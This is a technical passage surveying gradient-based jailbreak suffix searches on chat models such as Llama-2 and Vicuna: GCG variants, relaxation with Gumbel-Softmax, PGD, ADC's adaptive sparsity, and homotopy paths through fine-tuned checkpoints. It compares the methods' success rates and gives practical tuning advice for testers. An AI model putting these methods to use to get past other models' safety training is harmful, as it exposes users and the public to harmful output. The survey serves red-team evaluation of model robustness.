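On Llama-2, a step with annealing took 2.7 seconds instead of 9.2 and used a quarter of the computation. A rule for accepting worse suffixes doesn't save computation by itself, so the annealed version presumably tested fewer candidates per step. Plain GCG might have done just as well with the same smaller batch, and only running it that way could rule this out.

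The paper is mainly about probe sampling, in which a small model screens the candidates and the target model checks only the most promising. Probe sampling raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 69% to 81%, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness helped. Annealing also adds randomness, but combining it with probe sampling lowered the rate to 74%, so randomness alone doesn't explain the improvement.

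### Holding the temperature constant

Later methods mostly changed how GCG chooses tokens and kept the temperature constant. The original Faster-GCG always tried the highest-ranked tokens first, which amounts to zero temperature. It also kept a list of the suffixes it had already tested so it would not test them again.

In an experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Li and colleagues removed one component of their method at a time, and three people judged each response. The full method succeeded on 34% of requests. Drawing tokens at random from the shortlist, which is equivalent to an infinite temperature, lowered this to 26%. Removing the shortlist lowered it to 14%, the largest drop.

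The list matters so much because greedy token choice makes each step deterministic. A search that returns to an earlier suffix will test the same swaps, choose the same one and repeat the same loop until the budget runs out. Plain GCG has some protection because it draws its swaps at random. In a small test of it, only 5.9% of evaluations were repeats, so little computation was wasted.

A 2026 revision of Faster-GCG keeps the list but samples tokens by their rank, at a constant temperature of τ = 0.1. Ranks have the same scale on every model, so a tester doesn't have to adjust τ to the size of the derivatives. The revised method averaged 69.5% across five models, compared with 65.8% for GCG. It led GCG by 8 points on Llama-2, whereas the original version had led by 44 at the same budget. The researchers had changed the test conditions between versions, including dropping a system prompt that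 told Llama-2 to be safe. GCG's score on that model rose from 5% to 58%.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness in the forecasts. GCG's forecast combines the direction of a swap with its length, so a distant token can score well even if its direction is far from steepest descent. TAO-Attack first keeps the 256 tokens whose directions are closest to steepest descent. It then draws from them with probability proportional to exp(S/γ), where S is the forecast fall in loss and the temperature γ stays at 0.5. It still chooses greedily among the tested suffixes.

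Their tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat separate the effect of temperature from the rest:

| Search | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 55% | 702 |
| GCG with temperature sampling of tokens | 55% | 687 |
| Direction-first sampling | 65% | 620 |
| Direction-first sampling with a loss that penalizes refusals | 100% | 261 |

Temperature sampling alone did not raise the success rate. The direction filter added 10 percentage points, and the new loss, together with a simpler target opening, added 35. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a test set of 20 requests. If so, the direction filter led to success on only two more requests.

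Xu and colleagues also varied γ in the complete attack. The success rate was 95% at 0.4, 100% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.6, a gap that may come from a single request. This range is too narrow to show how a cold or very hot search would perform.

They also proved a limit on how much progress the temperature can cost. With k tokens to choose from, the average forecast fall in loss is at least

S_max − γ × ln k

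where S_max is the largest forecast fall available. The same argument applies to T-GCG's choice among 100 suffixes. On average, the chosen suffix has a loss at most T₂ × ln 100 above the best one, which is 2.3% of the current loss at α = 0.005 and 4.6% at α = 0.01. To bring the loss from 2 to 0.2 in 200 steps, a search has to lower it by about 1.1% per step. These are worst cases, but they show how even a small α could cancel most of the progress, which may be why T-GCG did worse at α = 0.01.

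### Signs of a wrong temperature

A tester can't copy a temperature from these experiments to another model, because the right value depends on the scale of the losses and derivatives. The agents in *Claudini* spent many of their trials tuning settings such as temperature schedules, and added random perturbation of stalled runs only when tuning stopped helping. A tester who tunes a new schedule should also tune plain GCG, or gains from tuning will look like gains from the schedule.

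A search that is too cold often tests the same suffixes again. The program can store every suffix it has tested and count the repeats. The 5.9% repeat rate that Li and colleagues measured is only a rough reference point, because it came from runs of 100 steps with 64 candidates each. A rate that keeps rising suggests that the search is stuck among the same suffixes.

An early plateau at a high loss, such as one after 50 of 500 steps, also suggests that the search froze too soon. A plateau close to zero loss means that the search has reached its target. Xu and colleagues treat the loss as converged when its average over the last five steps differs by less than 0.0015 from its average over the five before. This threshold needs adjusting for other loss functions.

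If three runs on the same request with different seeds end at losses of 0.2, 1.1 and 1.9, at least two of them probably got stuck in poor basins. Similar losses are less informative, since every run may have ended in the same wide basin.

If the temperature is too high, the loss keeps fluctuating well above the lowest value recorded so far, and the program seldom picks the best suffix in the batch. To check, the tester can continue from the current suffix for a few dozen steps at zero temperature. If the loss drops quickly, the schedule ended at too high a temperature.

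If a search seems too cold, one way to check is to reheat it, cool it more slowly, and see whether the loss ends lower. If it doesn't, the problem may be the objective or the allowed moves, or the model may have no failure that the search can reach.

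## Turning a relaxed prompt back into real tokens

Relaxation represents each position in a suffix as a mixture of tokens, which lets gradient descent adjust all 20 positions at once, while a GCG step changes only one. Feeding mixtures to a model requires access to its internals, so a tester who attacks through ordinary text has to turn them back into real tokens.

### Mixtures and the discretization gap

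The weights at one position are never negative and sum to 1. The set of all such weights is the probability simplex. It is a line segment for two tokens, a triangle for three, and a shape with 32,000 corners for Llama-2's vocabulary. Each corner puts all the weight on one token, and only the corners correspond to real text.

The model receives a mixture as the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings:

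e(π) = Σ_j π_j × e(j)

where π_j is the weight of token j and e(j) is its embedding. The usual way to round a mixture is to keep the token with the largest weight at each position. The discretization gap is the loss of the rounded prompt minus the loss of the relaxed one.

Take a suffix with two positions, each of which can hold token A or token B. Let u be the weight on B at the first position and v the weight on B at the second, and suppose the loss is

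L(u, v) = 0.2 + 5 × (u + v − 1.2)²

| Real suffix | u | v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| A B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B B | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |

Gradient descent from an even mixture moves both weights equally and stops at u = v = 0.6, where the loss is 0.2. Rounding both positions gives B B and raises the loss to 3.4, a gap of 3.2. The search has missed two suffixes with much lower losses.

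Now suppose the tester rounds only the first position to B and continues gradient descent on the second. The weight v falls to 0.2, which brings the loss back to 0.2. Rounding the second position then gives B A, with a loss of 0.4. Gradual rounding helps because the positions still free can compensate for those already fixed. The final suffix also depends on the order, since fixing the second position first would have given A B.

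A rounded prompt can be unrelated to the task the relaxed prompt performed. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained embedding vectors to make GPT-2 Large perform five text-classification tasks, while pulling the vectors towards unrelated texts, such as random sentences or the instructions for a different task. On news classification, the vectors rounded almost exactly to the unrelated text, while average accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.3%. Because the researchers chose the unrelated texts deliberately, the experiment shows how much rounding can lose rather than how much it usually loses. Such vectors were easier to find for larger models.

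### Gumbel-Softmax and a falling temperature

A program can draw a random token by adding noise to every token's score and picking the highest total. Picking a maximum gives gradient descent nothing to work with, so Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced it with a smooth formula:

y_j = exp((θ_j + g_j) / T) / Σ_m exp((θ_m + g_m) / T)

Here θ_j is the adjustable score of token j, y_j is its weight in the mixture, and T is the temperature. The noise g_j is −ln(−ln r), where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each token.

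Suppose the noisy scores of two tokens are 1 and 0. At a temperature (T) of 2, the higher-scoring token makes up 62% of the mixture. Its share rises to 73% at T = 1 and to more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. A low temperature produces nearly real tokens, but the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. Raising the temperature steadies the gradients but moves the mixtures further from real text. Jang and colleagues start high and stop at a small temperature above zero. They found that many schedules worked for training image models. For predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, a constant temperature of 1 was enough.

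Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, turned this method into GBDA, the early relaxation attack that GCG outperformed in 2023. GBDA keeps a score for each token at each position. At each step it draws noisy mixtures, computes their loss and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. It then draws real prompts from the final distribution and tests them until one works or it reaches a limit. Guo and colleagues included the repeated draws because a real prompt can fail even when the relaxed loss is low. The method worked well on text classifiers, cutting BERT's accuracy at sorting news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%.

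GBDA's formulas contain one temperature and no rule for lowering it, but adding a cooling rule would not by itself make the search settle on one prompt. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out that a low temperature sharpens each sample without making the underlying scores favour one token more strongly. Suppose the highest-scoring token at each of 20 positions has a probability of 0.8. At a low temperature, nearly every sample looks like a real prompt, but only 1.2% of samples contain all 20 of those tokens. A tester who rounds by taking the highest-scoring token at each position therefore gets a prompt that the search has rarely tested.

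When Geisler and colleagues tuned GBDA for a comparison on chat models, they tried 256 settings, half of them with an annealing scheme from earlier work. GBDA still barely raised the probability of the target answer.

Soft-GCG, by Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, uses the same relaxation and lowers the temperature throughout the run. At the end it takes the highest-scoring token at each position. The paper describes a linear schedule and a three-phase schedule, whose phases explore, refine and then solidify the suffix:

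| Point in the run | Linear | Three-phase |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Halfway | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| Three quarters | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| End | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The schedules have nearly the same temperature in the middle of the run and differ mainly at the end. If two tokens have noisy scores 0.3 apart, the weaker one still has about 5% of the weight at T = 0.1 and practically none at T = 0.01.

Cakar and colleagues don't compare the two schedules in their results or report a run at a constant temperature. They see Soft-GCG's success as evidence that annealing can overcome the discretization gap, but they don't give the loss before and after rounding. Their results therefore can't show how much either schedule contributed to that success.

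Soft-GCG is fast. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it finished in about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and had a higher success rate by prefix matching. But prefix matching is an easy test to pass. In another experiment in the same paper, harmful requests with no suffix scored 39% by prefix matching, and a GCG suffix scored 76% by prefix matching but zero with both judge models. When Soft-GCG reached 100% on the smallest Gemma 3 model, the model's answers had become incoherent.

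### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues adjust the weights themselves instead of scores behind them. Each step of their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), has four parts:

1. Change all the weights by gradient descent. Some may become negative, and the sum may no longer be 1.
2. Move to the nearest point on the simplex. The program subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, so that the rest sum to 1.
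3. If the weights at a position are too evenly spread, push them away from an even mixture.
4. Round a copy to real tokens, compute its true loss, and save it if it is the best so far.

Projecting the weights onto the simplex already removes tokens with low weights. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. For one prompt on Falcon-7B-Instruct, PGD narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

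The third part measures the spread of the weights with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of their squares. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have an index of 0.48. If the schedule caps the index at 0.32, the program changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2.

The schedule gradually strengthens this constraint at first. The constraint strength and gradient step size then follow a cosine curve that declines smoothly and jumps back to its starting value, a little like reheating. If the search goes too long without improvement, the program returns to the best real prompt it has saved.

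The constraint made little measurable difference. On Vicuna-7B, the average loss was 0.085 (standard error 0.010) without it and 0.078 (standard error 0.009) with it. Geisler and colleagues conclude that most of PGD's advantage over GBDA comes from the choice of relaxation. PGD also depends less on its final mixture, because it tests a rounded prompt at every step and returns the best one.

After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna-7B, the success rate by prefix matching was 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. PGD's time is an average over 25 prompts that it processed in parallel.

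### Keeping the vectors near the vocabulary

Regularized relaxation does without a schedule for rounding. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, let gradient descent move the embedding vectors freely, even to points that no mixture of tokens can reach. They discourage it from straying too far by adding a penalty to the loss:

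(λ/2) × Σ_i ‖e_i − ē‖²

where e_i is the vector at position i, ē is the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, and λ sets the strength. The strength stays constant during the run. At the end, the program replaces each vector with the nearest token.

Suppose the only two tokens have embeddings of −1 and +1, so their average is 0. Rounding a vector at +5 to the nearest token moves it by 4, which could change the loss a lot. The penalty limits how far rounding can move the vector by pulling it closer to the vocabulary, but it doesn't make the vector settle on one token. If the penalty is too strong, the vector ends up near 0, halfway between the two.

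Jacob Chacko and colleagues apply the penalty through weight decay, a standard optimizer setting that pulls the vectors towards zero, because the average embedding is close to zero. They tested it on 200 requests and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models agreed:

| Weight decay | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 19.5% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 58.5% |

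The penalty more than tripled the success rate on Vicuna but raised it only slightly on Llama-2. The best penalty strength may also differ between the models, although results for the two nonzero settings differ by only five requests on Llama-2. The penalty probably helps by shrinking the discretization gap, but it also changes how gradient descent moves, and the researchers didn't report the loss before and after rounding.

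They also reimplemented PGD and gave every method 250 steps. On Llama-2, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of requests and GCG on 13.5%. Equal step counts put PGD at a disadvantage because its steps are much faster. When Geisler and colleagues timed both methods on Vicuna, a GCG step took about 90 times as long as a PGD step. At the speed they measured, 250 PGD steps would take about nine seconds.

### Adaptive sparsity

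Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded the result of an unrestricted relaxation. Most positions still held mixtures of many tokens, so rounding moved them a long way. Their method, ADC, limits how many tokens each position may mix and tightens the limit as the attack gets closer to its target. The limit, or sparsity, is

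S = exp(number of target tokens that the model predicts wrongly)

| Wrong target tokens | Tokens allowed per position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 148 |
| 10 | 22,026 |
| 11 or more | no limit with a vocabulary of 32,000 |

After each gradient step, the program computes a number S and keeps the S largest weights at each position. It sets the other weights to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1. It then rounds a copy of the suffix to real tokens and stops if that copy works.

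When S is not a whole number, different positions get different limits. Hu and colleagues give the example of S = 1.2 with 20 positions. Since 0.2 × 20 = 4, the program picks four positions at random and lets each mix two tokens, while the other 16 hold one token each. The average is (4 × 2 + 16 × 1) / 20 = 1.2. As in the two-position example, the free positions can compensate for the fixed ones. The program chooses again at random at each step, so a fixed position may be free again later.

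The formula can't produce 1.2, because a whole number of errors gives 1, 2.7, 7.4 and so on. The paper also defines S as exp(loss), which gives 1.2 when the loss is 0.18. The two definitions can give very different values. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.6, it predicts all ten correctly, so the error count gives S = 1, but the summed loss is 5.1, which gives S = 165. A tester who reimplements ADC has to decide which definition to use, and whether to sum the loss or average it over the target tokens.

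Under either definition, the schedule can reverse. If a tighter limit makes the model's predictions worse, S rises and the positions can mix more tokens again. In T-GCG, the temperature for choosing among tested suffixes also follows the loss. The drawback is that a run with many wrong target tokens gets little or no pressure towards real tokens, so the failure of its rounded prompts is weak evidence about the model.

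In methods with softmax scores, including GBDA and Soft-GCG, a token seldom returns once a falling temperature has pushed its weight close to zero, although the random noise occasionally raises the weight again. This happens because the gradient on a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight. Other things being equal, a token with a weight of 0.0001 gets a gradient 5,000 times smaller than one with a weight of 0.5. ADC also avoids this problem, because it changes the weights directly, so a token whose weight it has just set to zero can return at the next step.

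### Constant sparsity against adaptive sparsity

The best evidence that a discretization schedule matters comes from an experiment in which Hu and colleagues replaced the adaptive limit with a constant one. They used 520 AdvBench requests and a judge model:

| Sparsity | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 29.0% | 63.1% |
| Constant 2 | 62.3% | 98.8% |
| Constant 3 | 0.0% | 98.5% |
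| Adaptive | 96.2% | 99.8% |

With a constant sparsity of 1, the search rounds every position at every step and gets little benefit from relaxation. With a constant sparsity of 3, the search never has to reduce a position to one token. A good mixture may then turn into a bad prompt when the program rounds it, which would explain the zero success rate on Llama-2. The attack probably still works on Vicuna because so many suffixes do. GCG alone succeeded on 99.4% of the same requests.

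A tester who tuned this search on Vicuna would see almost no difference between sparsities of 2 and 3. If the tester then used 3 on Llama-2, the search would find no failures in 520 requests, and the model would look completely robust. The adaptive schedule found failures for about 500 of those requests. The difference is too large to be chance, and it can't come from the objective or the suffix length, which stayed the same.

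A limit that falls on a fixed timetable might have done just as well as one that responds to the model's errors, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that. The optimizer's momentum, which carries part of each gradient step over into the next ones, also matters. With momentum set to zero instead of 0.99, the adaptive schedule succeeded on only 4.0% of requests on Llama-2, far fewer than a constant sparsity of 2 with the usual momentum.

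On the same 520 requests, GCG succeeded on 53.8% for Llama-2, using slightly more computation than ADC. This comparison is less controlled than the sparsity experiment, which compares ADC only with variants of itself. ADC starts from 16 random mixtures and tests a rounded prompt from each at every step, so it can test up to 80,000 prompts per request, while GCG moves to a new suffix only 500 times.

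The success rates are 2024 results on models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. The method is still in use, and the agents in *Claudini* built some of their attacks on it.

### Finishing with token swaps

Hu and colleagues also tried to make the models output exact strings, a harder task because every target token has to be right. They tested 574 strings on each model. ADC+ runs ADC from eight starting points and, if none succeeds, runs GCG for 100 steps on the suffix with the lowest loss.

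| Method | Computation | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 | 41.3% | 90.6% | 52.4% |
| ADC | 0.93 | 32.6% | 99.0% | 92.9% |
| ADC+ | 0.67 | 75.4% | 100.0% | 98.4% |

On Llama-2, the combination produced more strings than GCG and ADC added together, which would have covered only 73.9% even if they had succeeded on entirely different strings. The combination therefore produced at least nine strings that neither method produced in its own run, and it used less computation than either. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a lead, though it could account for some of the extra strings, since a second GCG run with a new random seed would also produce some that the first one missed.

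ADC slows down when the loss is already low because its gradient steps stay large throughout the run. Hu and colleagues considered shrinking the steps over time, but switched to GCG instead because this added fewer settings to tune. ADC can change every position at once, which suits the long early stage of the search, and GCG then checks the true loss of many single-token swaps, which suits the last few corrections. A tester who ran only one of them on Llama-2 would miss many strings that the model can produce.

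The second stage barely mattered on ordinary harmful requests. On Llama-2, ADC+ succeeded on 96.5% of them and ADC alone on 96.2%. Cakar and colleagues likewise found no need for GCG steps after Soft-GCG, but they scored their attacks by prefix matching, which is much easier to satisfy than an exact string match.

### Cooling too fast in other fields

None of these red-team experiments varies only the speed of cooling. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues did so for program synthesis, where a system infers a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026). Their network develops its own vocabulary of program tokens and learns to use them through Gumbel-Softmax. They lowered its two temperatures from 8.0 and 2.0 to 0.5 over different numbers of steps, then held them there for the rest of the 100,000 training steps.

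| Steps of cooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 to 100,000 | 1.00 |

All the runs had the same total length, so the fast-cooling ones had more than 90,000 further steps at the final temperature and still didn't recover. Above the threshold, slower cooling didn't improve results further. The task was simple, shifting a list of numbers to the left. Each figure is an average over three seeds, so the 0.41 may combine successful and failed runs. *HQ-VAE* (2024), a study of networks that compress data into discrete codes, similarly found worse reconstructions when the Gumbel-Softmax temperature fell too quickly.

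In *LGQ*, Altun, Cakiroglu and colleagues (2026) also varied the starting temperature. Their image tokenizer describes each picture with codes from a 16,384-entry codebook, and a poor training run leaves most entries unused.

| Temperature | Share of the codebook in use |
|---|---|
| Constant 0.1 | 4.33% |
| 0.5 falling to 0.1 | 8.37% |
| 1.0 falling to 0.1 | 47.66% |
| Constant 1.0 | 52.86% |
| 2.0 falling to 0.1 | 77.18% |

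The tokenizer did as well at a constant temperature of 1.0 as on the schedule that fell from 1.0. Both did better than a constant 0.1, so the tokenizer needed a warm start and not a falling temperature. The hottest start did best, but the training runs were short, and Altun and colleagues leave open whether its advantage would last in longer ones.

Starting at a low temperature probably harms softmax-based prompt searches too. A low-temperature softmax sends almost all the gradient to the options that already lead, so the rest have little chance to catch up.

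Altun and colleagues' success with a constant warm temperature does not carry over to relaxed prompts. They use the temperature only to compute gradients, and the tokenizer always picks a single code when it processes an image, so it has no discretization gap. A relaxed prompt at a constant warm temperature can remain a mixture until the end. When Macfarlane and colleagues search for a program after training, they avoid the gap by executing the final mixture without rounding it, because rounding could change the result. A red-teamer who attacks a model through text can't submit a mixture.

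The step counts don't carry over to prompt search either. Both systems train a whole network, whose weights can adapt to the discrete codes over many thousands of steps. In a prompt search the model stays fixed and only the suffix changes, so we can't use the 10,000 steps of cooling in program synthesis to estimate how many steps a suffix needs.

A tester can look for the threshold by repeating the search on a model with known failures, halving the cooling rate each time, until the success rate stops rising. Recording the loss before and after rounding also helps. If the relaxed loss is high, the search didn't solve even the relaxed problem, and slower rounding is unlikely to help. If the relaxed loss is low but the rounded loss is high, the solution was lost in rounding, and a slower schedule or a final stage of token swaps may recover it.

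## Starting from an easier version of the problem

Gradually rounding a relaxed prompt is one form of continuation, the easy-to-hard schedule that starts each problem from the solution to the previous one.

### A family of loss functions

*Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (2023) gives the standard description, a family of functions H(x, t) in which x is the input and t runs from 0 to 1. H(x, 1) is the real loss, and H(x, 0) is a function that the tester can easily minimize. The search works like this:

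1. Find the minimum of H(x, 0).
2. Raise t by a small amount.
3. Start from the last solution and take small improving steps until none is left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until t = 1.

Unlike annealing, continuation changes the loss itself and usually accepts only improvements. The tester has to choose the easy function, the route from it to the real loss, and the size of the steps in t. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) states that there are infinitely many easy functions and routes, and that the quality of the final solution depends critically on the choice.

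### Graduated non-convexity

Blake and Zisserman (1987), in *Visual Reconstruction*, developed an early version for computer vision. They wanted to smooth the noise out of an image without blurring its edges. For a single line of pixels with measured brightness dᵢ, the program looks for values uᵢ that minimize

F = Σ (uᵢ − dᵢ)² + Σ g(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

The first sum keeps the result close to the data. In the second, the penalty g grows with the square of the difference between neighbouring pixels, up to a fixed maximum. A large jump therefore adds no more to the sum than a moderate one, which allows sharp edges. But each gap between pixels can be either smooth or broken, so the objective for a line with N gaps can have up to 2^N local minima, which is more than a million for 20 gaps.

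The sharp corner where g reaches its ceiling causes the trouble. Blake and Zisserman replaced it with an arc that curves downward. If the arc is gentle enough, the upward curve of the data term outweighs it and F becomes convex, or bowl-shaped, so descent from any starting point reaches the same minimum. The program then sharpens the arc in stages, doubling its curvature each time and starting each stage from the previous solution.

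The current solution's real loss first rises and then falls, so the search crosses a barrier without any random moves.

Blake and Zisserman showed that the method handles isolated edges correctly. It can fail when two edges are close together and both are barely strong enough to detect, so they saw no point in looking for a general proof. Other plausible convex functions did not lead to the global minimum, so the method's success depended on a convex function designed for this problem.

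### Gaussian smoothing and a missed minimum

Gaussian smoothing is a more general way to build the family. It replaces the loss at each point with a weighted average of the losses around it:

H(x, σ) = ∫ L(y) k_σ(x − y) dy

where k_σ is a bell curve of width σ. The search starts with a large σ and reduces it to zero. Under mild conditions, enough blurring leaves only one minimum.

Take a loss with two dips:

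L(x) = 2 − exp(−x²/2) − 2 × exp(−(x − 5)²/0.02)

The dip at x = 0 has a width of 1 and a loss of 1 at the bottom. The dip at x = 5 is a tenth as wide, but its loss is nearly 0 at the bottom. Blurring by a width σ turns a dip of depth a and width s into one of depth a × s / √(s² + σ²), so the narrow dip fades much faster as σ grows.

| Blur σ | Depth of the wide dip | Depth of the narrow dip |
|---|---|---|
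| 2 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At σ = 5, the blurred loss has a single minimum at about x = 0.64. This minimum moves to 0.07 at σ = 2 and ends at 0. The narrow dip becomes a separate minimum only when σ falls below about 1.45, and the deeper of the two only below 0.18. By then the search has long since settled in the wide dip, where it finishes with a loss of 1.

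A slower schedule doesn't help here, because smaller steps in σ only follow the same path more closely. Restarts don't help either, because every run first slides to the same minimum of the blurred function. Plain gradient descent on the real loss would find the deep dip from a lucky start such as x = 5.2, but continuation erases the effect of the starting point. Agreement among ten continuation runs is therefore no evidence that they found the best minimum.

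Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, proved a limit on how bad the final loss can be:

final loss ≤ w₁ × (minimum of the blurred loss) + w₂ × √α

The weights w₁ and w₂ do not depend on the loss function. α, which Mobahi and Fisher call the optimization complexity, measures how much fine detail the loss contains, and a tester can sometimes calculate it without running the search. The bound doesn't guarantee a global minimum. Mobahi and Fisher say that continuation generally fails to find one, although in practice it often finds a better local minimum than gradient descent does.

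### Split and lost paths

The proof also assumes a continuous path of solutions. Mobahi and Fisher note that such a path may not exist or may not be unique. In one dimension, it exists and is unique if the curvature at the solution never reaches zero along the way.

The path a search follows can split as the blur shrinks. Suppose a loss has two equal dips of width 1, at x = −2 and x = 2. When the blur width σ is above 1.73, the blurred loss has one minimum, at x = 0. Below that value, x = 0 becomes a hump with a minimum on each side, and a tiny disturbance determines which minimum the search follows. Two runs with the same schedule could therefore end at different failures.

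With other families, a path can also end. The minimum the search is following becomes shallower, merges with a neighbouring hump and disappears, and the search moves down into a lower basin. *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization* (Dunlavy and O'Leary, 2005) lets the search jump to another path when this happens. Its basic method guarantees only a local minimum of the real loss.

To improve the odds, they follow several solutions at once. At each stage, the program makes randomly disturbed copies of its current solutions, improves them all, and keeps the best. Suppose each stage adds one copy at a uniformly random point, and the global minimum's basin fills a share V of the space. If n stages remain after this minimum has become the lowest one, the chance of landing in its basin at least once is

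1 − (1 − V)ⁿ

With V = 2% and ten stages, the chance is 18%. Dunlavy and O'Leary conclude that a path is worth following only if the right basin is larger along the way than it is in the real problem. Otherwise, annealing or random search would work just as well. Keeping only the best copy is also risky. In the two-dip example, at any σ above 0.18, the program would discard a copy in the narrow dip because the wide dip still looks better.

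### Weakening the model instead of blurring the loss

A Gaussian blur needs inputs that can change smoothly, which tokens can't. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the tokens discrete and changes the model's weights, which can vary smoothly.

The researchers first trained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests, saving checkpoints, or snapshots of its weights, along the way. In reverse order, these checkpoints run from a weakened model that is easy to attack to the original model. The search finds a suffix that works on a weak checkpoint, then uses it as the starting point for attacking a stronger checkpoint. Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so a suffix that works on one should need only a few changes to work on the next.

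The search itself is simple. It picks a position in the suffix, tries random tokens there and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues also ran this random-swap search directly on the real model, without the path. They used 200 requests and a judge model:

| Search | Llama-2, 500 iterations | Llama-2, 1,000 iterations | Llama-3, 500 iterations | Llama-3, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 28.0% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
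| GCG | 53.5% | 63.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
| Random swaps with the path | 86.5% | 99.5% | 46.0% | 76.5% |

Without the path, 1,000 iterations of random swaps found no failures for 125 of the 200 requests on Llama-2. The path search found a failure for at least 124 of those 125. On Mistral and Vicuna, every version of the token search succeeded on at least 98.5% of requests within 500 iterations, so we can't use those models to see a difference between versions.

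The path also helped GCG, whose success rate on Llama-3 rose from 59.0% to 77.5%. It did little for AutoDAN, a method that evolves variations of human-written jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN gained 7 percentage points on Llama-2 and lost 5 on Llama-3.

### How much of the gain comes from the path

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the schedule because the objective, allowed moves and judge stayed the same, but the budgets are harder to compare.

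Fine-tuning adds little running time per request when a tester can spread it over many requests. It took about 20 minutes, or 6 seconds for each of the 200 requests, while 1,000 iterations on one request took about an hour. For a tester with a single request, fine-tuning would add about a third to the running time.

A bigger problem is that the path search had more than the stated 1,000 iterations, by an unknown amount. To save time, the program skipped some checkpoints. It started with one halfway along the series, and after a success it jumped halfway to the real model. After a failure it went back to a weaker checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues did not count the iterations spent on the failed attempt.

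The results without the path give a rough idea of how much this could matter. On Llama-3, doubling the budget from 500 to 1,000 iterations raised the success rate of random swaps by 13.5 points. If each further doubling added as much, random swaps would match the path search with about 4.5 times the budget. On Llama-2, where doubling added 9.5 points, they would need about 90 times the budget. This crude extrapolation suggests that uncounted iterations could explain a good part of the gap on Llama-3 and very little of it on Llama-2.

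Wang and colleagues also weakened each model on all 200 test requests. The failures are still genuine, since the final suffix has to work on the unmodified model. But the path was fitted to these requests, so it might help less with requests not used in the weakening. When the researchers weakened the models with separate red-teaming data, checkpoints close to the real model were consistently harder to attack.

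### Do token gradients help?

Random swaps did surprisingly well for a search that ignores the model's gradients, so Wang and colleagues tested how useful the gradients are. For 20 requests and four suffix positions each, they tried every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by true loss. They compared this ranking with GCG's gradient-based ranking, using an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. GCG's rankings scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on the four models, and random rankings scored about 0.50. For image models, gradient rankings typically score above 0.90.

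The attack results suggest that gradients are of some use for choosing tokens, despite these scores. A GCG iteration takes 85% longer than an iteration of random swaps, so 500 iterations of GCG take slightly less time than 1,000 of random swaps. With those iteration counts, GCG succeeded on 53.5% of requests on Llama-2, compared with 37.5% for random swaps. On Llama-3, their success rates were about equal.

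The overlap score may measure the wrong part of the ranking. It compares the two lists at every depth, from the top token down to the whole vocabulary. It must give roughly equal weight to all depths, because otherwise two random rankings could not average 0.50. GCG needs good candidates only among its top 256 tokens, which are less than 1% of the vocabulary, so an improvement there would barely change the score.

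With the path in place, gradients made almost no difference, so the starting point apparently mattered more than how the swaps were chosen. GCG reached 99.0% on Llama-2 and 77.5% on Llama-3 with the path, while random swaps reached 99.5% and 76.5%.

### What NP-hardness does not show

Wang and colleagues also proved that finding the best input is NP-hard if the method has to work for every network. A method whose running time grew only as a power of the input's length could also be used to solve a large class of famous problems for which no method that fast is known.

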